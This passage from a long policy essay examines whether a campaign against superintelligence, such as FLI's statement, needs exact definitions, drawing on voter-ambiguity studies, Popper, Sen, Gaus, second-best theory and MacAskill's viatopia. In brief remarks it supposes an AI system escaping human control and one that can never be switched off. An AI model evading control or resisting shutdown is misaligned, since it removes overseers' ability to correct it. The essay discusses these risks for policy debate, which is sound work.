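Whoever revises a threshold also needs a reason to prefer one level to another, which more accurate measurement does not provide. Suppose a reporting duty costs $1 million per model and lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The duty is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than $1 billion of damage, the amount in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A ban that gives up $10 billion of benefits per model and lowers the chance by one percentage point is worthwhile only if the disaster would do more than $1 trillion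 of damage. Scher and colleagues are concerned about human extinction, so they accept a ban and set the threshold low. Somebody who expects at worst a costly cyberattack could agree with them about every model's training compute and still want a threshold a hundred times higher.

A threshold's purpose also determines when officials should raise it. If it is meant to give researchers time to build better monitors, officials should raise it when the monitors work. But good monitors are no reason to raise a threshold meant to protect jobs or to stop one country from dominating the rest. OpenAI's first limit would depend on monitoring, although its statement of 30 November also leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A developer could pass the monitoring test before society had decided.

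## Must a campaign be as exact as a law?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, invited people to sign its thirty-word Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories call for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement includes no compute threshold, test or list of dangerous abilities.

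If this were a statute, a court could do very little with it, and Hernández's objection to bans defined by an outcome would fully apply. But a campaign needs supporters first, and FLI found them in very different groups. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

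The thirty words don't define superintelligence. In the paragraph above them, FLI refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under Hardin's announcement, AI only has to outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at 60 tasks out of 100 would be superintelligent under the announcement but not under FLI's paragraph. FLI also didn't specify which scientists have to agree, or whether public acceptance is needed in one country or everywhere.

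The signatories' comments show how widely this can be interpreted. Russell wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers think could cause human extinction. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that people could, by definition, neither understand nor control superintelligence. If Fry is right, scientists could never truthfully agree that it was safe, and the ban would be permanent. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called such machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, so proof of safety might not satisfy him. Bengio, by contrast, described what researchers would have to work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence".

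### Dean Ball's objection

Ball, who prefers measures that help in many futures, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed it, reported the objection and answered it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argues that a ban would have to bind every country, because otherwise somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. Binding every country would take a global organisation with enormous power, which Ball considers worse. So anyone who turned the statement into a workable policy would produce a text that "would not feel nice to sign". If that is correct, the long list of names is good evidence of support for the wording but not for any particular policy.

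The safety condition bothered Ball most. He said he would have kept silent if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasts until somebody proves safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had imagined that FLI added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. Even so, a qualification meant to reassure people can raise a practical question that a blunter demand does not, such as which research would have to stop.

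Mowshowitz replies that the statement was meant to create *common knowledge*, not to serve as a detailed policy. Many people may privately oppose superintelligence, but they act differently once each of them knows that the others oppose it too, and that the others know this about them. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar defence and added that specific plans can come afterwards. Mowshowitz also applies Ball's test to the alternative. If the only alternative is to let companies build superintelligence as soon as they can, that policy would not feel nice to sign either. This seems right. Ball has identified a serious drawback of a ban, but he would need to compare it with the drawbacks of having none.

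Later events weakened another of Mowshowitz's points. He reads the statement as covering only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and he noted that its loudest critics expected no such action for several years. On that reading, a ban would have interfered with almost nothing in 2025. Within eleven months, OpenAI's president suggested that Astra might be AGI, and two members of Congress proposed a pause on the most advanced models. People who had signed up to a ban at some later date now had to decide whether they wanted one immediately.

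FLI's president, Max Tegmark, argued that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. British history partly supports both. Parliament did have to define a child, and the Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing anyone under nine and created inspectors to check compliance. But campaigners had not waited for a complete scheme. They built a movement around one specific demand, a ten-hour working day, and left inspection to Parliament.

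A more exact statement from FLI would probably not have won Ball over, because he and Tegmark disagree about more than its wording. Ball told Tegmark that they disagree about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. They later debated a ban in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a recording published by Shapira, and spent long stretches on recursive self-improvement and competition with China.

### Agreement without a shared theory

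The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a general defence of coalitions like FLI's in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. One person wants to protect an endangered species out of a duty to nature, another because the ecosystem depends on it, and a third because it might yield a medicine. They can pass a law together as long as nobody insists on a shared reason. Sunstein thought judges do this constantly, and that leaving deep disagreements alone helps people with different convictions live under the same decisions.

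Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers working on present harms, such as biased loan decisions, and those working on long-term dangers often seemed to be separate camps. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could keep their own views and still cooperate on selected policies that served both. For example, a rule that lets outsiders test a model could allow them to check both whether it discriminates and whether it helps people make weapons. MacAskill's viatopia would extend this approach from a single policy to a whole society, which people could aim for without agreeing on its final form.

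The Statement on Superintelligence fits part of Sunstein's description, since Bannon and Rice don't need to share a reason for signing. But Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle and disagree about what it requires, as the drafters of constitutions often do. The signatories agree on the word "prohibition", but there may be no law they would all accept, whereas the people who want to protect the species do agree on one. Ball's complaint is about the missing law, so replying that coalitions don't need a shared reason doesn't do much to answer it.

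### When somebody asks for details

In Britain's 2016 referendum, 52 per cent voted to leave the European Union. The ballot paper did not specify whether the country would stay in the single market or the customs union, and supporters of leaving disagreed about this. In March 2019 the House of Commons voted on eight possible ways forward and rejected every one. Britain left in January 2020, so the vagueness did not defeat the campaign, but some people who had helped to win the vote had little say over which version of leaving they got.

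The coalition against superintelligence could divide similarly. Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as one form the prohibition could take. Some signatories would accept its inspections and research limits. But the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected in his comment to AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. A law on chatbots and advertising might satisfy much of that complaint without stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

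Suppose that out of 100 signatories, 70 would accept a licensing system, 55 a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and 30 a permanent ban. Every version loses some signatories, as Ball's objection implies. Yet 70 people who want the same licensing system may get further with a legislature than 100 who have agreed only on a word. But those who want a permanent ban may see licences as permission to build superintelligence and campaign against them. It would be easy enough to ask signatories which of several drafts they would support.

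Officials have a different difficulty, because a minister who accepts the statement still can't tell whether to license laboratories, open talks with China or fund safety research. The wording also doesn't prevent a less sympathetic minister from appointing a friendly panel of scientists, commissioning a poll with a leading question, and announcing that both conditions had been met. It could also have the opposite result, that the conditions are never met. One of Mowshowitz's readers feared this and asked whether any technology from fire to mobile phones had ever satisfied both.

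Opponents can also fill in the details that a campaign leaves out. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, even though Moore, one of its signatories, wants companies to develop AI tools rapidly to cure diseases. Krishnan's description would have been harder to defend if FLI had attached even a short list of what would stay legal.

### Do voters mind vagueness?

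Political scientists have tested whether vagueness drives supporters away. For *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults online in August 2007. Respondents first chose their own position on a seven-step scale, from a large increase in government services to a large cut. They then chose between a candidate who named one step and a candidate whose position covered three. In the first pairing, the vague candidate promised to "increase" or "decrease" services without saying how much. Half the respondents saw candidates with party labels, and the rest saw candidates identified only by letters.

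In theory, the result depends on how voters feel about risk. On a scale from 1 (a large increase) to 7 (a large cut), a voter who wants no change is at 4. A precise candidate at 2 is two steps away. A vague candidate who promises an increase might turn out to be one, two or three steps away, which averages two. If each extra step bothers the voter equally, the two candidates are equally good. If the voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, it is 4 for the precise candidate and averages (1 + 4 + 9) / 3 = 4.67 for the vague one, so this voter should prefer the precise candidate.

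Overall, vagueness had little effect on candidates' support. Tomz and Van Houweling compared each respondent's choice between two precise candidates with their choice between an otherwise identical pair in which one was vague. Becoming vague gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points without party labels and 2.1 points with them, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Among members of the candidate's own party, the gain was 5.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 9. That estimate depends on very few people, because vagueness won over seven of the 114 respondents and lost one. Respondents also guessed that their own party's vague candidate was about a third of a step closer to their views than the middle of the candidate's range. They were not reliably pessimistic about vague candidates from the other party.

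In one comparison, though, voters preferred the precise candidate. When that candidate stood exactly in the middle of the vague candidate's range and neither had a party label, only 32 per cent chose the vague one, compared with 50 per cent when the candidates had party labels. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that the pairing without labels made vagueness look like a fault, since nothing else separated the candidates. But a campaign deciding how precisely to word a single aim faces much the same comparison.

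Vagueness did worse in a test with a real politician. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas ran a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential race. The ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren.

These results carry over to AI only in part. An election has to produce a winner, so voters choose among the candidates on offer, but someone who dislikes a petition can ignore it. Respondents also knew the range of policies that a vague candidate might adopt. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, uncertainty*, argues that models of choice under risk can't fully explain how people vote in real elections. That doubt applies even more strongly to superintelligence, because nobody can draw up a comparable list of seven possible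 positions. A campaign that draws equally on Bannon's audience and Rice's also can't rely on party loyalty to make people assume the best. Perhaps trust in particular signatories has some of the same effect, at least until those signatories disagree in public.

### Imagining a better society

The statement describes something to prevent, but psychologists have also studied how people respond to other imagined futures. In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 people in eight studies to picture the year 2050 after a particular change. Depending on the study, the world had limited climate change, abortion laws had become looser, marijuana was legal, or a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how crime, inequality, technology, values and people's character would differ from today. The expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was the only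 one associated with support for the change across all these subjects.

Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013) reports that expectations about technology and crime also mattered, but only for some issues. Bain told Raw Story that the finding "cuts both ways", because an opponent who persuades people that legal marijuana would damage their character could turn them against it. The studies averaged only about 74 participants each and measured associations, so people who already favoured legalisation may simply have imagined a kinder result. If the pattern holds for AI, a campaigner or a company would do better to describe how people would treat one another than how fast the machines would be.

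*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on whether imagining an ideal society changes people's attitudes. In one, with 201 Americans, participants who described their own ideal society were more willing to take part in changing society than a control group who did not (4.76 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation). They were also less satisfied with society as it is, by nearly half a standard deviation. In another experiment, with 197 people, describing the ideal society before the present one increased willingness to act, but describing them in the reverse order did not.

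Each participant described a different utopia, so people did not need a common picture to feel motivated. But Fernando and colleagues measured only a general willingness to seek change, through activities such as volunteering or giving money, and the participants might have worked for opposing causes. A campaign has to get people to support the same thing, so the finding does not show that a vague campaign would work.

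Later findings are more mixed. In *What could be?* (2025), Lizzio-Wilson, Thomas and colleagues ran experiments in which supporters of causes such as climate action or gun control imagined an ideal future, and found few significant effects. When they looked more closely at the 509 people who did the exercise, the group most willing to act had imagined a future that was both fairer and possible. In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues studied climate action with samples of 413 and 440 people. Imagining a good future gave people hope, which strengthened their intention to act, but it also made them less afraid, and fear can move people to act too. Campaigners on superintelligence rely heavily on fear, so adding an attractive alternative might weaken some of their existing support while attracting new people.

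*Greens or space invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, is the study closest to AI. It compared two attractive cities of the future. Some participants imagined a city where advanced computers and robots met almost every need and everyone was wealthy. Others imagined one with clean energy, healthy surroundings and just enough for everybody. In the first experiment, with 124 people, those who liked the green city more were also more motivated to change society, while liking the high-tech city made no clear difference. In the second, with 288 people, participants thought ordinary people could do more to bring about the green city than the high-tech one, which helped to explain the green city's effect. But the second experiment measured environmental goals and actions, which gave the green city an obvious advantage.

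The high-tech city closely resembles the abundance that AI companies promise. A company needs investors and customers, and it loses little if people like its vision and then do nothing. But campaigners who want to change how AI develops need people to act, so they would have to explain what someone who doesn't build AI could contribute. A more precise definition of superintelligence doesn't provide that kind of detail.

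### Can a clear proposal create its own support?

Adding detail to a proposal can win support as well as lose it, because people can't back an option that nobody has described, and many wait to see who else backs it. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978), each person joins once enough others have joined. Suppose five legislators would support a bill after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 colleagues respectively had done so. The first signs alone, the second follows, and eventually all five have signed. This works only if each legislator can tell how many colleagues support the bill. If the first had signed only a statement that could mean either licences or a permanent ban, the second would not know whether the bill had any supporters yet.

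So Mowshowitz's argument about common knowledge is also a reason for a campaign to become more exact. A broad statement can show that many people are worried, but it takes a specific proposal to show that they would vote for the same thing. A proposal can also fail easily in the model. If the second legislator needed two colleagues to go first instead of one, the bill would never get more than one supporter.

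The American nuclear freeze campaign shows both the power and the limits of a clear proposal. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters who knew little about missiles could understand the proposal, and about a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to protest against the arms race. Fear of war under President Reagan also helped the campaign. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution, which was loose enough that members could also support a new missile, the MX, which the House voted to fund later that month.

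An exact proposal can also harm people who never supported it. In March 2023 FLI published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz declined to sign, and complains that opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI. He prefers a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and proposed no policy. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran three of the leading AI companies, signed it. Their signatures helped make concern about the risk respectable, but signing didn't require them to change their plans, so it gave little evidence that their companies would accept restraint.

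### Hype for and against AI

Some critics think vague language about AGI mainly benefits the people who sell AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, treats AGI as a myth in *Artificial Power* (2025) and calls it an argument to end all arguments. Complaints about a company's electricity use or market power seem petty if people expect a machine to cure diseases and repair the climate soon. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves describes a long-running pattern of overpromising in which uncertainty about AGI helps attract investment and makes democratic oversight look out of date. If a promise has no date or test, people can also keep believing it after almost any disappointment.

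The companies' own conduct gives this criticism some support. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI precisely, by a profit figure, when money depended on it. Kokotajlo remembers hearing people at OpenAI say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let them build it. But the criticism is wrong if it means that "AGI" refers to nothing real. Models were producing groundbreaking mathematics by 2026, and a company can exaggerate even a very powerful technology.

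Campaigners exaggerate too. Hardin's announcement claims that leading AI experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. Some do, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put even AGI more than twenty years away. That panel has tended to underestimate progress, so the experts FLI had in mind may prove right. Still, the announcement presented one side of a dispute as the experts' view.

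FLI's use of its own poll was worse. Only 5 per cent of Americans supported the current state of AI development, and Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) describes the option that 5 per cent supported as "fast, unregulated development". Someone who wanted fast development with a few rules could reject that, and so could someone with no view on superintelligence. The better figure is the 64 per cent who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, a large majority that makes the exaggeration unnecessary.

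The financial motive applies much less equally to AI companies and the nonprofits that warn about them. A company can raise billions of dollars if people believe its promises. A nonprofit may receive more donations if people believe its warnings, but the ban it wants would destroy much of the companies' value. This makes the warnings harder to explain as a sales technique, though it doesn't make them true.

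Warnings can still help the companies, whatever the campaigners intend. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and presents them as threats. Someone who reads that AI may soon overpower humanity could reasonably decide to buy shares in the company that makes it. A government could decide that its own country must build superintelligence first. FLI tries to discourage such a race by asking for a prohibition, but a reader can accept its description of the danger and still reject the ban.

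Critics also worry that warnings about a future catastrophe distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about these present problems throughout. The experiments measured individual concern, and people can worry about several things at once. A legislative committee has a limited number of hearings, so hearings on superintelligence may still come at the expense of a bill on biased hiring software.

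## Does policy need a picture of the society it aims at?

Imagining a better society can motivate people to act, but a government might choose good policies without imagining one. Philosophers debated this long before anyone applied the question to AI. Karl Popper thought governments should look for suffering and remove it. Amartya Sen thought they could rank their options without any idea of the best possible society. But A. John Simmons and Gerald Gaus each explained how a series of sensible improvements might lead to the wrong kind of society.

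### Removing evils one at a time

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper described two kinds of reformer. The *Utopian engineer* draws up a blueprint for a whole society and rebuilds everything to match it. The *piecemeal engineer* looks for the most urgent evils and changes institutions, such as unemployment insurance or the schools, one at a time. The blog post *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reposts Popper's 1940 lecture on political ideals and reality as a criticism of programmers who would rather start again than repair what they have.

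Popper's best argument is that governments can learn more from the mistakes of small reforms than from those of rebuilding a whole society. If a government changes unemployment insurance and poverty rises, it has a fair idea of the cause. If it replaces property law, schools, courts and industry together and output falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Rebuilding a society also takes decades, and people may want something different before the work is finished. Because the work disrupts many lives, the planners will hear complaints throughout and be tempted to ignore the ones that reveal real errors. Popper added that people can usually agree that hunger and unemployment are bad, even if they can't agree on a perfect society.

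Much of AI policy fits this approach. A regulator can correct biased hiring software or a chatbot that harms children without any theory of the good society, and can try another rule if the first one fails. But Popper recommended piecemeal reform partly because a mistake in one institution does limited damage and is fairly easy to fix. A mistake that lets an AI system escape human control would be neither, and the government might not survive to learn from it.

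MacAskill objects instead that solving problems one by one gives no way to rank problems that arrive all at once. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, replied that AI killing everyone soon would also be a near-term problem. Wiblin has a point, since Popper wanted reformers to begin with the greatest and most urgent evils, and human extinction would rank high among them. Popper's approach has more trouble with harm that nobody feels or complains about yet, such as a political system that would leave people in 2100 no means of changing it.

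The philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) thinks avoiding disaster is too small an aim. His essay *Principles for a New Utopianism* draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century, as Popper did, but concludes that people still need visions of utopia, provided they hold them with "humility and hope". The essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to a company that is trying to build AGI.

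### Comparing two mountains

Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that most choices don't require a picture of a perfectly just society. Someone who has never heard of Everest can still find out that Denali is about 300 metres higher than Kilimanjaro. People campaigned against slavery without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be like. In the same way, a legislature can decide that AI companies should report serious incidents within 15 days, because that is better than no reports.

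Sen also warned that an option can be closer to the best one than another option is and still be worse. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. So even a government with a picture of the ideal society could not simply choose the policy that would make society most like it.

Simmons replied in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that comparing heights is not enough for someone trying to reach the highest summit. Denali is higher than Kilimanjaro, but climbing it doesn't bring a climber any closer to the top of Everest. Suppose a government could put all advanced AI in the hands of one careful company. That might be safer than today's competition, but if the company then becomes too powerful to break up, the country may no longer be able to reach a much better arrangement.

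In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus works out when a picture of the ideal society is useful. He treats every possible society as a place on a landscape, where better societies are higher. If the landscape is one smooth hill, each step upwards leads towards the top, and a government can follow Sen's advice. If the heights are completely random, knowing where the top is doesn't help, because a place's height is no guide to the heights around it. A picture of the ideal is useful only between these extremes, where there are several hills and the nearest is not the highest.

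Even then, people know far more about societies like their own than about very different ones. They may have to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a larger, uncertain one in another direction. Gaus did not think they should always choose the larger one. He feared that people devoted to an ideal would keep giving up real improvements for something they had probably misjudged. He preferred an open society in which groups with different ideals explore and learn from one another. His argument supports finding out what better societies might be within reach much more strongly than it supports heading straight for one.

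### When part of an ideal is worse than none

Economists have a formal version of Sen's point about wine. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be desirable. Suppose a monopoly's factory pollutes a river. An ideal economy would have neither the monopoly nor the pollution. But a monopolist keeps its price high and sells less, so a government that breaks it up without controlling pollution may get cheaper goods and a dirtier river.

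The same thing could happen with AI. In this invented example, the ideal society has many independent groups that control advanced AI and a reliable way for them to enforce safety rules on one another. The numbers are units of benefit.

| | No joint enforcement | Reliable joint enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated control | 4 | 6 |
| Dispersed control | 1 | 10 |

Dispersed control adds four points when enforcement exists, because no single group can dominate the others, but subtracts three when it doesn't, because every group is tempted to skip safety tests before a rival does. A government that pursues the ideal by starting with the easier part could therefore disperse control first and lower the score from 4 to 1.

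A government that only compares its next steps does better. It rejects dispersal, which would lower the score to 1, and introduces enforcement, which raises it to 6. Dispersal would now raise the score to 10, so the government adopts that too. In this example, Sen's method reaches the best society without anyone having imagined it beforehand.

It doesn't always work, though. Suppose enforcement alone were worth 3 instead of 6, perhaps because a few powerful companies would use the inspectors against their critics. Each single step would then make things worse, and a government that takes only steps that help would stay at 4. It would have a reason to introduce both reforms together only if somebody had worked out that the combination is worth 10.

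The order of the reforms can also close off options. With the original numbers, suppose that companies with joint enforcement use it to keep new competitors out for good. Starting with enforcement then leads permanently to 6. Starting with dispersal leads to 10 if enforcement follows and to 1 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that enforcement follows, its expected result is 1 + 9*p*, which is more than 6 only when *p* is above five-ninths, or about 56 per cent. Gaus worried about this choice between a safe gain and a better society that the government may never reach.

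In both of these harder cases, the government needs a picture of the society it is aiming at, but only a small one. It has to know how two institutions affect each other and whether it can still add one once the other is in place. It doesn't need to know how people will spend their time or what they will believe.

### Directions without a destination

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to give governments guidance that does not depend on any one ideal. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, they call their method a "vector field". A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, like the wind arrows on a weather map. In their version, each point is a political outlook, and the arrow shows how people with that outlook should change their priorities if superintelligence is on its way.

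The method looks for a simple function *f* that takes the importance *X* somebody now gives to an aim such as economic equality and returns *f*(*X*), the importance they should give it in *Y*, the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. A socialist and a libertarian start with very different values of *X* and may end with different values of *f*(*X*), but they may both have reason to move in the same direction. The method depends on finding patterns that many outlooks share, because a function with a separate answer for every ideology would be no better than a lookup table.

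In their example of a guaranteed basic income, the world economy grows so much that 5 per cent of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, that takes an output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how one measures output, or about six doublings. Someone who opposes a basic income today because it would take a large share of output and discourage work would have less reason to oppose one that took only 5 per cent, and someone who already supports it would have even more reason to.

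Bostrom and colleagues sort the aims that deserve extra weight into four groups:

| Group | What should count for more than it does now |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Getting the benefits of safe superintelligence, and getting them soon; AI safety; drastic measures to stabilise the world if nothing else would prevent catastrophe; avoiding chaos |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone; resources for many values that are cheap to satisfy; reasonable continuity in who holds wealth and power |
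| Population | Preventing the mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; planning how many new minds to create |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding among decision-makers; the ability to act fast; protection for principles such as consent, which very persuasive AI could undermine |

Bostrom and colleagues support the aim of universal benefit with the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, she bears part of the risk, so on most ideas of fairness she should receive part of the gain. They also think that in a very rich world, whether the richest actors give anything matters more than how much they give. If 0.1 per cent of one country's output could give everybody on Earth an excellent life, the disaster would be for that country to give nothing. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after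 the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

Officials can use the method without first settling their political differences. But it only shows which directions policy should move in, not how far. Bostrom and colleagues put both speed and safety in the efficiency group, and they don't calculate how much of one is worth giving up for the other. They accept that the balance between reaching the benefits eventually and reaching them soon depends on a person's values.

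A set of arrows can also mislead for the reason Lipsey and Lancaster gave. One aim under allocation is to keep the concentration of wealth and power from growing unnecessarily. In the example above, a government that pursued this aim first and left enforcement for later would fall from 4 to 1, although both aims were right. Bostrom and colleagues partly guard against this by asking for proposals that do well on every aim at once. They leave the design of such proposals to later work, and a government would need to know how the parts interact to design one.

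### A society on the way to somewhere else

Viatopia is MacAskill's name for an intermediate society to aim for, one that is well placed to find a good future. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) points out that a teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still tell that a good education will help. Similarly, MacAskill thinks people can describe viatopia before they know what that good future is.

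MacAskill developed the idea of viatopia from the *long reflection*, which he and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted earlier. In the long reflection, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes time to work out what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats this as only one form viatopia could take. He adds that the reflection might not take long, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

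To describe viatopia further, MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who used *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's *societal primary goods* are things that would help a society whatever future its members preferred. He adds a set of conditions that would help the society steer, and calls both lists provisional.

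| Societal primary goods | Conditions for steering well |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Many possible futures remain open |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | People are able and willing to reflect on their values |
| Ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | Better arguments win over time |
| Ability to gain from trade | Decisions help people achieve what they value |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | These arrangements are hard to overturn |

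A footnote also defines viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, has an expected value of 54. It counts as a viatopia, although few people would call a 40 per cent risk of extinction "on track". For moral views that don't allow this sort of arithmetic, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The same society would fail that test, so a government that adopted viatopia as its goal would still have to choose between the definitions.

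Wiblin asked in the 80,000 Hours interview whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous idea, since it seems to say only that people should get to a position from which they will probably reach a good future. MacAskill replied that it is a framework for organising thought, but that it does rule some things out. Somebody with a fixed utopia might want to build an AI that believes in their favourite moral theory and hand the world over to it. Anyone aiming for viatopia should reject that plan, because the theory might be wrong and nobody could correct it afterwards. This restriction is important for companies that decide what values to train into their models.

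MacAskill promised in his January essay that later ones would discuss what viatopia might look like in practice. By June 2026, his page at Forethought, the research group where he works (*William MacAskill*), listed twelve more pieces, none with "viatopia" in the title. Several deal with related subjects, including world government, an international AGI project and the character of AI systems. He said more about viatopia in the interview Wiblin (2026) published as *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. There he favoured spreading power widely, but mostly he listed questions that any account of viatopia has to answer, such as who should hold power, whether AIs or future generations should have any, when to make the biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through markets. He said his own views on these questions change a lot. So viatopia is not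 yet specific enough to guide a government that has to design institutions.

### Is a waystation easier to describe than a utopia?

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The education example is a partial answer. People with very different aims all need to be alive and to have a way to correct mistakes, so one can recommend those things with more confidence than a particular religion or economic system.

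Other items on the list are less neutral. Thomas Nagel complained in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods help some ways of life more than others. Money, for example, is more useful to somebody with private ambitions than to somebody who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of community. Material abundance and advanced technology raise the same problem for a whole society, since a community that values simplicity might regard both as obstacles. MacAskill could answer that a rich society can decide to live simply while a poor one can't decide to be rich, but that assumes abundance won't change what people want before they decide.

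Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that better arguments can win when people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about values, convincing enough for everyone to accept. MacAskill is also unsure that people would converge on one moral view, even after a lot of reflection, so he prefers a route that doesn't depend on it, in which groups with different values make deals. If one group cares about preserving life on Earth and another wants as many happy lives as possible, the first could look after the Earth while the second settles distant star systems, and each might get nearly everything it wants.

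Such deals are harder if both groups want to fill the universe with happy lives but disagree about what happiness is. If they split the resources equally, each can get half of what it wants. Using all the resources for a compromise kind of life is better for both only if each group considers that life more than half as good as the kind it prefers, and MacAskill guesses that this would be rare. His biggest worry about the approach is extortion. If people will pay to close cruel farms, somebody may demand money by threatening to open the cruellest one imaginable.

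A commenter, Simon, thought existing institutions might be enough. He suggested preventing any one company from controlling superintelligence, taxing harm to third parties, and otherwise leaving the outcome to markets. Ord replied that even perfect markets guarantee only an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which could still leave billions poor. Simon agreed that redistribution mattered too. The theory of the second best adds another difficulty. Even the guarantee Ord described holds only if every market works properly, and if one doesn't, making another more competitive may do harm.

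Simon also asked for cases where aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions than piecemeal reform, since most reformers already want peace, prosperity and safety. The clearest cases are irreversible choices. A reformer in Popper's tradition might accept an AI system that ended poverty but could never be switched off, while someone aiming for viatopia would have a strong reason to refuse it.

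The two approaches can be combined. In another comment, Charbel Raphael proposed using local experiments and a budget for urgent problems together with viatopia as a shared aim that doesn't dictate the final destination. He considers the shared aim the hardest part. A reader of Forethought's newsletter was more pessimistic and called the hope of a useful consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself".

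### Would viatopia speed AI up or slow it down?

MacAskill's main example of a question that piecemeal reform can't answer is whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Speeding up could cure diseases and end scarcity sooner, while slowing down would give people time to improve security, wisdom and international cooperation. His two lists don't answer the question either, because they include both material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe, and he gives neither a weight.

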